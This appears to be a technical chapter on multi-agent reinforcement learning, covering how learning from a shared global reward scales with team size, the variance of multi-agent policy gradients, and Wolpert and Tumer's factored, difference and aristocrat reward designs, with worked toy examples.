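In *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem*, Scarlett and Cevher (2017) studied a problem closely related to coin weighing, in which each test reveals how many items in a pool carry each label. Without noise, the number of tests needed grows as $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of items. With noise whose variance is proportional to $n$, they proved that finding every label takes at least on the order of $n\log n$ tests. Even if a small fraction of the labels can be wrong, the number of tests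 must still grow at least in proportion to $n$.

A rough calculation for the 80/20 task gives a similar answer. If the learner fixes its joint actions in advance, its uncertainty about the right actions contributes a variance of $0.09n$ to the total reward, against $0.16n$ of noise. Both grow with $n$, so a trial carries about

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{0.09}{0.16}\right) \approx 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

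however large the team is. Getting 95% of the agents right requires about 0.71 bits per agent, and therefore at least 2.2 trials per agent, or some 220,000 trials for 100,000 agents. Bagnell and Ng's looser estimate is thus about the right size for noisy rewards, although their theorem concerns exact ones.

Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, has found the same linear growth. In *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, Rejwan and Mansour (2019) studied a learner that chooses $k$ of $n$ options in each round and observes only the noisy sum of their rewards. They proved that finding a set whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

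Their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this when the options differ by similar amounts. It takes $2k$ options, divides them into two halves in $2k$ ways, and measures each half. The divisions follow a Hadamard matrix, a table of $+1$s and $-1$s arranged so that any two options fall in the same half as often as in opposite halves. To estimate one option, the algorithm takes the total of the half that contains it, subtracts the total of the other half, and sums these differences over all the divisions, which cancels out every other option. The estimates are as precise as those from testing each option alone, but they take twice as many rounds.

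*Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (2025) covers the harder case in which an adversary sets the rewards. Worst-case regret, the reward lost relative to the best fixed choice, is $S$ times as large for a learner that chooses $S$ options per round and sees only their total reward as for one that sees each chosen option's reward. The paper relates this to the number of observations, which is one per round instead of $S$.

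### What local rewards change

If the learner could see each agent's local reward, the noiseless task would take one trial, because every agent that earned 0 would then switch. In the 80/20 task, each trial would give every agent a hint that is correct with probability 0.8. If each agent followed the majority of its hints, 35 trials would be enough for a 95% chance that all 100 agents are right, and 66 would be enough for 100,000 agents.

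Bagnell and Ng proved that this logarithmic growth extends to tasks with many states and steps if the learner uses the local rewards to build a model of the system. The learner uses records from an exploration policy to estimate how each agent's next state depends on its action and its neighbours' states, and what local reward the agent earns.

The theorem requires that at most $B$ agents, including the agent itself, directly influence each agent's state, and that the learner knows which ones they are. The exploration policy must also visit every combination of states in a neighbourhood often enough, which Bagnell and Ng call a fairly strong assumption. Random actions satisfy this assumption if the starting states are random, but large neighbourhoods require many trials. If each agent has two equally likely starting states, a particular combination for 5 agents occurs at the start of one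 trial in 32 on average, and one for 20 agents in about one in a million. Finding the best policy for the estimated model can also take a lot of computation, although Bagnell and Ng much prefer this to collecting more real experience.

Their first experiment used the 80/20 task, with 400 agents according to the text and 200 with "20% noise" according to the figure. One learner saw only the global reward and used least squares to estimate each agent's contribution. The other saw the local rewards and needed far fewer trials. A gradient-based learner using the global reward did significantly worse than both. The comparison somewhat favours local rewards, because least squares cannot separate $n$ unknown effects in fewer than $n$ trials, even without noise.

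Bagnell and Ng also plotted how many samples each learner needed to reach a target reward as the team grew to 400 agents. They describe the target as near-optimal reward in the caption but as a quarter of the optimum in the text. The caption must be closer to correct, since random play in this task already earns 62.5% of the optimum.

The second experiment simulated computers in a ring. Each computer failed at random, more often if a neighbour had failed, and the agents chose when to reboot machines to keep as many running as possible. Both learners used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, but one used the global reward and the other used only rewards from each agent's neighbourhood. The local version learned much faster with 10 and 20 agents, and it needed essentially the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents. The global version's results were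 consistent with the number of examples needed growing roughly linearly with the number of agents. However, the local learner did not build a model of the whole system, so the theorem does not cover it, and it is not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy.

### Tasks that escape the bound

The lower bound assumes that each agent's right action is independent of the others'. If all the agents have the same right action and the learner knows this, one trial in which everyone plays action 1 is enough to identify it, whatever the size of the team. If the agents belong to ten known groups whose members should act alike, the learner has only ten bits to find.

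A good default policy also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the learner has a default action for each agent, and the default is right for all but $d$ agents. This is the coin problem with $d$ false coins, for which Bshouty gives a fast method that takes about $2d\log(n/d)/\log d$ weighings, ignoring smaller terms. With 100 exceptions among 100,000 agents, this is about 300 weighings.

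The agents' contributions may also differ in size. In an example that Doerr discusses, the first agent's right action is worth 1, the second's 2, the third's 4, and so on, doubling each time. Every combination of right and wrong actions then gives a different total, so one trial reveals all the right actions. This works only if the learner knows which agent has which value and can read the reward exactly. With 100 agents, the learner must distinguish $2^{100}$ possible totals.

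In more realistic tasks, local interaction can keep a method's complexity from depending on the size of the whole network. The complexity of Qu and colleagues' method depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, meaning the agents within a chosen number of links of a given agent. Increasing that number brings the method's policy closer to one that small changes cannot improve, and the error shrinks exponentially. More recent methods, such as Le and Ta's, combine local rewards with a graph of which agents affect which.

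## Why policy-gradient estimates get noisier with more agents

In the plus-or-minus-one game, each added agent raised the variance of every other agent's gradient estimate by 1. Most tasks last more than one round, and an action can change the situation the whole team faces later. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to such tasks and derived a bound on the extra variance that is also proportional to the number of other agents.

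### Two estimators of the same gradient

At step $t$, the team is in state $s_t$, the agents choose a joint action $a_t$, and each agent receives the global reward $G_t$. The agents try to maximize the expected return $J$, the expected value of $G_0 + \gamma G_1 + \gamma^2 G_2 + \dots$. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less.

The joint action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policies. Agent $i$'s own action value averages this over what the other agents might do:

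$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

For the agent at junction 37, $Q_i$ is the value of an east–west green light given how the other 99 junctions usually behave, while $Q$ is its value given the specific settings at those junctions.

The multi-agent policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which agent $i$ should change its parameters $\theta_i$:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

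This is the earlier one-step formula repeated at every step, with $Q$ in place of $G$. A learner can estimate it by sampling the sum inside the brackets, which gives the joint-value estimator $\hat g_i^{\text{joint}}$. Replacing $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $Q_i(s_t,a_{i,t})$ in that sum gives the own-value estimator $\hat g_i^{\text{own}}$. Both estimators have the same mean because the agents choose their actions independently given the state.

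In the plus-or-minus-one game, $Q$ equals $G$, so the joint-value estimate is $G\,a_i$, which has variance $n-1$. Agent $i$'s own action value is $Q_i(a_i) = a_i$, so the own-value estimate is $a_i^2 = 1$ in every episode and has zero variance.

Knowing the joint value does not help an agent find better joint actions. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each have three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11. If agent 1 chooses the first and agent 2 chooses the second or third, they earn $-30$ or 0 respectively. A centralised critic quickly learns that the best joint action is worth 11. But while agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's first action earns $(11-30+0)/3 \approx -6.3$ on average, and this average determines the expected update with either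 a centralised or a decentralised critic. Both agents therefore move away from the best joint action.

### One term per agent

Kuba and colleagues use advantages to bound the difference between the estimators. The advantage of a joint action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over joint actions drawn from the policies. Within a state, $V(s)$ is constant, so $A$ and $Q$ have the same variance there.

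Their Lemma 1 splits the joint advantage among the agents. Imagine putting the agents in any order and revealing their actions one at a time. Before the first action is known, the expected return is $V(s)$, and after the last one it is $Q(s,a)$. Let $A_j(s,a_{1:j-1},a_j)$ be the change when agent $j$'s action becomes known, given the actions of the agents before it. These changes add up to the whole difference:

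$$A(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(s,a_{1:j-1},a_j).$$

Each change averages to zero over agent $j$'s possible actions, whatever the earlier agents did. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and by Lemma 2 the variance of $A$ is the sum of their expected variances.

Lemma 3 removes the dependence on the order. It uses each agent's local advantage $A_j(s,a_{-j},a_j)$, which is how much better the agent's action is than its average action when everyone else's action is already fixed:

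$$\mathrm{Var}[A(s,a)] \le \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}\big[A_j(s,a_{-j},a_j)\big].$$

This is known in statistics as the Efron–Stein inequality. The two sides are equal when the agents' effects on the reward are additive. When actions interact, the right-hand side includes the interaction's variance once for each agent involved. For example, if two agents choosing at random earn 1 for matching and $-1$ for differing, the reward and each agent's local advantage all have variance 1, so the bound is 2.

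### The bound on excess variance

At a single step in a given state, the variances of the two estimators differ by the average of $(Q - Q_i)^2$ times the squared length of the score. The quantity $Q - Q_i$ is the joint advantage of the other $n-1$ agents once agent $i$'s action is known, so Lemma 3 applies to it. Kuba and colleagues then replace the score and the local advantages with their largest possible values and add up the steps. The result is their Theorem 1:

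$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat g_i^{\text{joint}}\big] - \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat g_i^{\text{own}}\big] \;\le\; \frac{B^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\ne i}\epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

- $B$ is the greatest length that agent $i$'s score can have.
- $\epsilon_j$ is the largest absolute value of agent $j$'s local advantage in any state and for any joint action, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of the $\epsilon_j$.
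- $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ comes from adding $\gamma^{2t}$ over all steps. It is 1 for a one-step task and about 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$.
- The variance of a gradient with many components means the sum of the components' variances.

In the plus-or-minus-one game, $B = \epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the bound is $n-1$, which equals the variance found earlier. Subtracting the same state-dependent baseline from both estimators would not change the difference between them. Kuba and colleagues show that a baseline that also depends on the other agents' actions can reduce it.

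### How loose the bound can be

In other games the bound can be far too high. In the majority vote with 101 agents, $\epsilon$ is again 1, because an agent's vote decides the result when the others are tied. The bound is therefore 100, while the actual variance is just under 1. Ties are rare, so using the average squared local advantage instead of the largest would lower the bound to about 8. The rest of the gap arises because the bound counts interactions between agents more than once.

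The bound is also linear in $n$ only if $\epsilon$ stays fixed as the team grows. $\epsilon$ shrinks if the global reward is an average, and may grow if many agents can interfere with each other.

The proof for tasks with several steps has a gap because it adds the variances of the steps as if they were independent, but on a real trajectory one step affects the next. Suppose agents $i$ and $j$ choose $+1$ or $-1$ at random at each of two steps, with $\gamma = 0.5$, and agent $i$'s only parameter is its average action. The first reward is agent $j$'s first action. The second is the product of both agents' first actions and agent $i$'s second action. The bound is 1.33, but the actual difference in variance is 2, because agent $j$'s first action affects both terms of agent $i$'s joint-value estimate in the same direction.

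Allowing for this covariance adds at most twice the product of the own-value estimator's standard deviation and the square root of the original bound. If the own-value estimator's variance and $\epsilon$ do not grow with the team, this extra term grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound still grows linearly for large teams.

### Moving the noise into the critic

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner knows $Q$ and $Q_i$ exactly. If the learner uses the observed return in place of $Q$, its gradient estimate is noisier than the joint-value estimator, because the return also depends on all agents' later actions. A learner that uses a critic has to train it on those same returns.

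The own-value estimator has little noise because $Q_i$ is already an average over the other agents' actions, but a critic must first learn that average from $G$. In the plus-or-minus-one game, learning whether $Q_i(+1)$ or $Q_i(-1)$ is larger takes $4(n-1)$ episodes, the same number the agent needed without a critic.

Errors in a critic can also do more lasting damage than noise in a gradient estimate. Fresh noise averages out over successive updates, but a critic that wrongly ranks $-1$ above $+1$ will push the agent in the wrong direction at every update until new data corrects it. However, a critic can combine data from many earlier updates, which helps if the policies change slowly enough that old episodes still describe how the teammates behave.

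Lyu and colleagues also assume fully trained critics in their theory, and call the assumption "unrealistic". In practice, they expect a trade-off between noisier updates from a centralised critic and less accurate values from separate ones. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares more kinds of critic and reaches a similar conclusion. Critics with higher gradient variance tended to have less bias during training, and no kind was best on every task.

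Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include the critic's errors in the variance of the gradient estimate. If the errors have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ whatever the agents do, they add $\sigma^2$ times the average squared length of the score to it. Syed and Bai argue, without proving it, that $\sigma^2$ will be larger for a critic whose inputs include irrelevant agents. This seems likely, because a critic for junction 37 that also receives data on the lights on the far side of the city has to learn from noisy data that those lights make no difference.

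### Measuring the variance directly

Yang and Liu avoided the problem of learned critics by measuring the variance in their one-step congestion game, which had as many resources as agents. If $x_k$ agents chose resource $k$, which had capacity $c_k$, the global reward was

$$G = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{x_k^2}{c_k}.$$

They drew the capacities at random between 0.5 and 1.5 and gave each agent a fixed, randomly generated policy. They then sampled 4,000 joint actions, multiplied each agent's score by $G$ minus its exact expected value, and measured how far the resulting estimates were from the true gradient. They repeated this for five draws of capacities and policies at each team size.

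Yang and Liu describe the variance as growing "almost linearly", but the 640-fold rise between 5 and 1,500 agents corresponds to $n^{1.13}$. They do not explain the difference in their appendix, but they show there that the number of resources grew along with the number of agents, which accounts for much of the difference.

A simplified version of the game has an exact answer. If every capacity is 1 and every agent chooses uniformly at random, the variance is

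$$\frac{2(n-1)^3}{n^2}.$$

The variance is 5.1 for 5 agents and 2,994 for 1,500, which is 585 times as large. The number of *other* agents rises from 4 to 1,499, or 375 times. The remaining factor of 1.56 comes from choices among five resources being less varied than choices among 1,500. Both effects matter only in small teams. Going from 750 agents to 1,500 multiplies the variance by 2.004, so the measured excess over linear growth probably comes mostly from starting the comparison at 5 agents. The unequal capacities and uneven policies in the real experiment presumably explain the rest.

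In the same game, Theorem 1 gives only a loose upper bound on the variance. In the rare case where all the other agents crowd onto one resource, an agent that joins them lowers $G$ by roughly $2n$, so $\epsilon$ grows with the number of agents. For 1,500 agents in the simplified game, the bound is about 13 billion. Because the theorem allows the variance to grow with the cube of $n$, the evidence for linear growth comes from the experiment and the exact calculation.

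### Batch size and learning rate

If each update averages the estimates from $K$ episodes, $K$ must grow in proportion to the variance to keep the noise constant. By Yang and Liu's figures, a team of 1,500 needs about 640 times as many episodes per update as a team of 5.

The alternative is to take smaller steps. Suppose an update moves the parameters by $\alpha$ times an estimate with mean $g$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the slope of $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The expected improvement in $J$ is then at least

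$$\alpha\|g\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\left(\|g\|^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

Noise adds nothing to the first term, which is the gain from moving in the right direction, but it increases the possible loss from overshooting. The step size that maximizes this guaranteed improvement is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If each agent has the same signal and noise as in the plus-or-minus-one game, then $\|g\|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = (n-1)/K$ for each agent. The best step is $K/(K+n-1)$ of the noise-free step, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the same fraction. Making as much progress as one noise-free update therefore takes $K+n-1$ episodes. For 100 agents, this gives:

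| Episodes per update | Best step, relative to no noise | Episodes for the progress of one noise-free update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 9% | 109 |
| 99 | 50% | 198 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1,099 |

Small batches with small steps use the fewest episodes but require many more updates. Increasing the batch to 10 episodes raises the total number of episodes only slightly, while a batch much larger than the number of agents mostly wastes data. Every batch size requires at least 100 episodes in total.

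This calculation assumes that $L$ does not grow with the team, which may be false when actions interact strongly. Yang and Liu make the same assumption in their convergence proof. When the target accuracy is high, the learning rate in that proof must be roughly inversely proportional to the variance, so the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to it.

Reusing data also limits the step size. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, makes several updates from each batch. It weights each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to discourage large policy changes. If the algorithm treats the whole team as one policy, it has to multiply all the agents' ratios. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) shows that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the number of agents once the policies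 have changed. If each agent's ratio has a variance of 0.01, the product has a variance of 1.7 for 100 agents and about 21,000 for 1,000.

Zhao and Li recommend adding up the rewards of the agents that affect each other, but weighting each agent's update by its own ratio alone. In a game with 20 agents, multiplying the agents' ratios together instead produced up to nine times the variance for the same expected gradient. The expected gradients match only at the first update. After that, an agent's own ratio corrects for the change in its own policy, but the batch still reflects how its teammates behaved before the update.

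Training a critic alongside the policies makes these settings harder to choose. Yang and Liu tried about 20 configurations of multi-agent PPO on a simulated cloud-computing task, mostly with 5 agents. With thousands of small-batch updates per episode, the critic explained up to 70% of the variance in returns, but the policies settled on poor, nearly fixed choices. With about 40 large-batch updates, the policies stayed varied, but the critic explained at most 30%. An intermediate setting oscillated for 1,000 episodes without converging. Cross-agent noise is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures in such a small team, especially since a test with 2 agents also failed. Yang and Liu also blame the task's varied servers and changing workloads.

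## Aligned rewards and learnable rewards

Larger batches, smaller steps and better critics all leave the reward unchanged, but a designer can also change the reward by giving each agent $i$ its own, $g_i$, that depends less on the other agents than $G$ does. The agent may then learn to raise $g_i$ at the expense of $G$. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a theory they called collective intelligence for choosing such rewards. It assumes only that each agent is fairly good at raising whatever reward it receives, so the designer needs no model of how the agents learn.

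### Scoring an agent's choice

The raw reward is a poor measure of how well an agent chose, because a good choice can earn little when the other agents choose badly. Wolpert and Tumer use a percentile instead, which they call the agent's intelligence. It is the share of agent $i$'s possible actions that would have earned no more than the action it took, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

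$$I_i(g_i;a)=\Pr_{a_i'}\big[g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\le g_i(a)\big].$$

If every alternative $a_i'$ counts equally, an agent with three actions of different value scores 1 for the best, 0.67 for the middle one and 0.33 for the worst. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.67. When every agent scores 1, no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action, so their joint action is a Nash equilibrium. With $G$ in place of $g_i$, the formula measures how good the agent's choice was for the group.

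Wolpert and Lawson, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, measured this score in a simulation of 50 agents. Each agent could raise, lower or keep its own number, and $G$ was a complicated function of all 50 numbers. Agents that received $G$ averaged the same score as agents choosing at random. Agents scored much higher when they received a difference reward, which is $G$ minus what $G$ would have been if a default action had replaced the agent's own.

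### The central equation

Let $s$ stand for everything the designer controls, including the agent rewards. Let $I_g$ be the list of all agents' intelligences measured by their own rewards, and $I_G$ the same list measured by $G$. Wolpert and Tumer base their analysis on what they call the central equation:

$$P(G\mid s)=\int dI_G\,P(G\mid I_G,s)\int dI_g\,P(I_G\mid I_g,s)\,P(I_g\mid s).$$

It follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any system and predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because it splits the design problem into three parts.

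$P(I_g\mid s)$ describes how well the agents do by their own rewards. The signal-to-noise ratio affects this term, because an agent that cannot detect its own effect on $g_i$ will not reliably choose actions that raise it.

$P(I_G\mid I_g,s)$ describes whether choices that are good by the agents' own rewards are also good by $G$. This is where alignment enters.

$P(G\mid I_G,s)$ describes how high $G$ is once each agent is choosing well given the others. The two neighbouring junctions stuck with the worse signal timings fail on this term because neither agent can raise $G$ alone.

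In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) associates these three factors with machine learning, economics and search, respectively. Economists who design incentives study alignment closely, but in Wolpert's view they almost never consider whether an agent can detect its own effect. The choice of agent rewards mainly affects learning and alignment, so the theory concentrates on those two.

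### Factoredness

Formally, a reward is factored if, for any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ and any $a_{-i}$,

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big[g_i(a_i,a_{-i})-g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]=\operatorname{sgn}\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i})\big].$$

Wolpert proves that a reward is factored exactly when it is a function of $G$ and $a_{-i}$ that always increases with $G$. A designer can therefore subtract any term that does not depend on agent $i$'s action from $G$ and still have a factored reward.

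In a factored system, the Nash equilibria are the joint actions where no agent can raise $G$ by changing its own action alone. Agents' rewards are guaranteed to align with $G$ only when one agent changes its action at a time. Suppose two agents each choose between the same two actions, and $G$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If their actions currently differ, either agent could raise $G$ by switching alone, but if both switch at once, their actions still differ.

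Wolpert notes that factoredness "is simply a bit", because a system either has it or does not. For practical use, Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, define a degree of factoredness as the share of alternative actions for which the changes in $g_i$ and $G$ have the same sign. If the count includes only alternatives that change $G$, every factored reward scores 1.

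### Opacity and learnability

Opacity measures how much a reward depends on the other agents compared with agent $i$ itself. Wolpert and Tumer define it as a weighted sum over alternative joint actions $a'$:

$$\Omega_i(g_i;a)=\sum_{a'} w(a'\mid a)\,\frac{\big|g_i(a)-g_i(a_i,a_{-i}')\big|}{\big|g_i(a)-g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big|}.$$

The numerator is the change in reward when the other agents switch to $a_{-i}'$ and agent $i$ keeps its action. The denominator is the change when only agent $i$ switches. The weights $w$ depend on how likely the agents are to take each action.

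Wolpert and Tumer show that expected opacity limits how close to 1 an agent's expected intelligence can be. Low opacity is therefore necessary for good learning but not sufficient, although they say the bound is usually tight in practice. An agent can still learn from a noisy reward, as agents in the plus-or-minus-one game do from $G$ if they get enough episodes. Low opacity may not be enough if the agent has too many actions to try. Suppose an agent has a million actions, exactly one of which earns anything, and the other agents don't affect its reward. Its reward has no cross-agent noise, but the agent will need about half a million trials on average to find the right action.

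Learnability is roughly the inverse of opacity. In the version that Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999, and that Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use with deep networks, it is a ratio of two averages:

$$L_i(g_i;a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i'}\big|g_i(a)-g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}'}\big|g_i(a)-g_i(a_i,a_{-i}')\big|}.$$

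Agogino and Tumer instead take the ratio for each alternative and then average the ratios. This can go wrong when some changes by the other agents cancel out. In the plus-or-minus-one game, for example, one agent may switch from $+1$ to $-1$ while another does the reverse. $G$ then stays the same, so the denominator is zero and the average becomes infinite, even for a reward as noisy as $G$.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of language models and defines opacity more simply, as the variance of agent $i$'s reward over the other agents' actions, with $a_i$ fixed. This definition is safe for comparing rewards that all consist of the full team reward minus some baseline, as those in *COSAC* do. It would mislead a designer who compared $G$ with $G/n$, which has a smaller variance but is no easier to learn from.

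### Both measures in the plus-or-minus-one game

In the plus-or-minus-one game, the natural local reward is the agent's own choice, $g_i=a_i$. If agent $i$ switches from $-1$ to $+1$, this reward and $G$ both rise by 2, so both have a degree of factoredness of 1.

Their learnability is very different. Suppose all the agents choose at random, and take both averages over random starting actions as well as random alternatives. Redrawing agent $i$'s action changes $G$ by 2 half the time and by 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Redrawing the other $n-1$ actions changes $G$ by an average of about $2\sqrt{(n-1)/\pi}$. The learnability of $G$ is therefore

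$$L_i(G)\approx\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n-1}}.$$

This gives a learnability of 0.30 for 10 agents, 0.089 for 100 and 0.0089 for 10,000. The earlier count of $4(n-1)$ episodes is therefore about $\pi/L_i^2$, so halving the learnability quadruples the number of episodes an agent needs. The local reward does not change when the other agents redraw their actions, so its learnability is infinite at every team size.

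By these measures the local reward is better in every way, but only because no agent's choice in this game affects another's contribution.

### An easy reward that teaches the wrong action

Suppose 100 agents each route one vehicle across a city. The side road always takes 60 minutes. The main road takes 0.6 minutes per vehicle on it, so it takes 30 minutes with 50 vehicles and 60 minutes with all 100. $G$ is minus the total travel time, and an agent's local reward is minus its own travel time.

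Suppose each of the other 99 agents takes the main road with probability 0.7. Agent $i$ saves 17.8 minutes on average by taking it too. The main road's travel time has a standard deviation of only 2.7 minutes, so agent $i$ will almost certainly be able to detect the saving after one trip on each road. But it delays about 69 other vehicles by 0.6 minutes each, so total travel time rises by 23.8 minutes after subtracting its own saving. An agent that received $G$ would have to detect that loss against a standard deviation of about 110 minutes. This would take about 335 episodes by the two-standard-deviation test used earlier.

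The agents with local rewards quickly learn to use the main road, which is never slower for them than the side road. With all 100 vehicles on it, total travel time is 6,000 minutes, compared with 4,500 if they split evenly between the two roads.

Here $G$ is the sum of the local rewards, so it rises whenever every agent's reward rises. Wolpert and Tumer call this property weak triviality and use road traffic to show that it does not guarantee alignment, because each driver's choice can help that driver and harm the others by more.

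*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen where only one chef could supply ingredients. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the rewards for intermediate steps. When only the chef that took each step received its reward, the team's return fell to 0.4. In one of these tests, usable ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because supplying the other chef no longer earned the supplier anything.

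### Why the two goals conflict

In general, a reward cannot both be factored and have zero opacity. A reward with zero opacity does not change when the other agents change their actions, so it depends on $a_i$ alone and ranks agent $i$'s actions the same way in every situation. A factored reward must match $G$'s ranking of those actions in every situation, so a reward can have both properties only if $G$'s ranking never changes.

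The plus-or-minus-one game meets that condition, but the road example does not. Agent $i$ reduces total travel time by joining the main road if 49 or fewer other vehicles are on it, but increases total travel time if there are 50 or more. Any reward that ignores the other agents must therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

Most designs, including Le and Ta's, therefore fall in between. Difference and aristocrat utilities stay factored while removing as much opacity as possible.

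### Mapping a reward before training

Agogino and Tumer use the two measures to compare rewards without training on each one. In their test task, 30 simulated rovers collect information by approaching points of interest. Only the closest rover to each point counts towards $G$. The local reward scores each rover as if it were alone, so a rover can raise it by approaching a point that another rover already observes from closer range, which adds nothing to $G$.

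Agogino and Tumer let the rovers act at random, recorded the situations that arose, and estimated factoredness and learnability in each. They then plotted the averages on a map, with closeness to points of interest on one axis and closeness to other rovers on the second.

The maps showed that each reward's quality varied from place to place. The local reward was misaligned more often than chance over much of one region. $G$ generally had low learnability, but it was adequate close to points of interest. A difference reward computed only from what a rover could observe was much better aligned than the local reward and easier to learn from than the full difference reward. Agogino and Tumer report that the maps made choosing a good reward about 100 times faster in the harder version of the task, where the points moved every episode.

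### When some misalignment is worth accepting

Statisticians face a similar trade-off between bias and variance. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so when data are scarce, a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. More data mostly averages out cross-agent noise, which resembles variance, but does not remove misalignment, which resembles bias.

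The plus-or-minus-one game shows how this could favour a flawed reward. Suppose a designer gives each of 100 agents a noise-free local reward but gets the sign wrong for ten of them. Those ten learn to choose $-1$, and the team earns 80 however long it trains. If the agents instead receive $G$, explore at random for 163 episodes and then commit to an action, about 10% choose wrongly. The flawed rewards are therefore better for shorter training runs and $G$ for longer ones. With 10,000 agents and the same 10% error rate, the break-even point is about 16,400 episodes.

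Wolpert and Lawson found this advantage in simulations where agents could see only part of the system. Each of 50 agents chose one of two actions, the joint action determined the final state $x$ through random linear equations, and $G$ depended on interactions between parts of that state. Let $x^{-i}$ be the final state with agent $i$'s action removed, and let $V(x)$ keep only the visible parts of $x$, either 75% or 25% of them. Wolpert and Lawson compared two rewards:

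$$g_i^{\text{aligned}}=G(x)-G(V(x^{-i})),\qquad g_i^{\text{misaligned}}=G(V(x))-G(V(x^{-i})).$$

The aligned reward is factored because its second term does not depend on agent $i$'s action. But its first term includes the parts of the system that agent $i$ cannot see, and the second term does not cancel the noise from them. The misaligned reward leaves those parts out of both terms, which removes much of the noise but also ignores any effect that agent $i$ has on them. The misaligned reward's degree of factoredness was about 90%.

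The misaligned reward performed better at both levels of visibility, and all the rewards based on partial information beat $G$. Wolpert and Lawson attribute the advantage to better signal-to-noise early in learning, so it might not last in a longer run. The two rewards also lack the same information, so the comparison does not show that misalignment would help agents that can see everything.

In the version of their nonlinear simulations where most directions of change lowered $G$, the misaligned reward with 75% visibility still worked well, but the one with 25% visibility did worse than both its aligned counterpart and $G$ itself. Some misalignment can therefore be worth accepting when it removes a lot of noise and the reward still captures most of what the agent affects.

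The comparison with bias and variance is limited, though, because squared bias and variance are in the same units and add up to the error, while no such formula combines factoredness and learnability. A degree of factoredness of 90% does not even determine how much misalignment lowers the global reward, because it counts wrong comparisons without weighing them by size. For example, nine correct choices that each raise the global reward by 1 do not make up for one wrong choice that lowers it by 100.

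Cross-agent noise, unlike variance, can hurt an agent even after it has finished learning. Wolpert points out that even an ideal learner may have an intelligence well below 1 if its reward depends heavily on things it cannot observe. Suppose an agent earns 1 for matching a partner whose choice it cannot see, and the partner chooses $+1$ in 60% of episodes. Its best strategy is to always choose $+1$, which is wrong 40% of the time. With two actions, a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.5, so the agent's average intelligence is 0.8 however much data it has.

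A misaligned reward can also become less aligned as the agents learn from it, because their behaviour changes. In the road example, when all the agents choose at random, an agent's own travel time and $G$ rank the two roads the same way half the time. Agents that follow this reward move to the main road, and once each takes it with probability 0.7, the two rankings almost always disagree. A map of the reward based on random behaviour would show 50% factoredness but not this decline.

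## Difference and aristocrat utilities

A factored reward usually has to depend on what the other agents do, but it can still contain much less of their noise than $G$ does. Wolpert and Tumer achieve this by subtracting from $G$ a term $h_i$ that depends only on the other agents' actions. They call the result a difference utility:

$$g_i(a)=G(a_i,a_{-i})-h_i(a_{-i}).$$

### Why every difference utility is factored

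If agent $i$ switches from $a_i'$ to $a_i$ while the others keep their actions, $h_i$ stays the same and cancels:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_i(a_i,a_{-i})-g_i(a_i',a_{-i})&=\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-h_i(a_{-i})\big]-\big[G(a_i',a_{-i})-h_i(a_{-i})\big]\\
&=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i}).
\end{aligned}$$

The agent's reward and $G$ change by the same amount, so they always change in the same direction.

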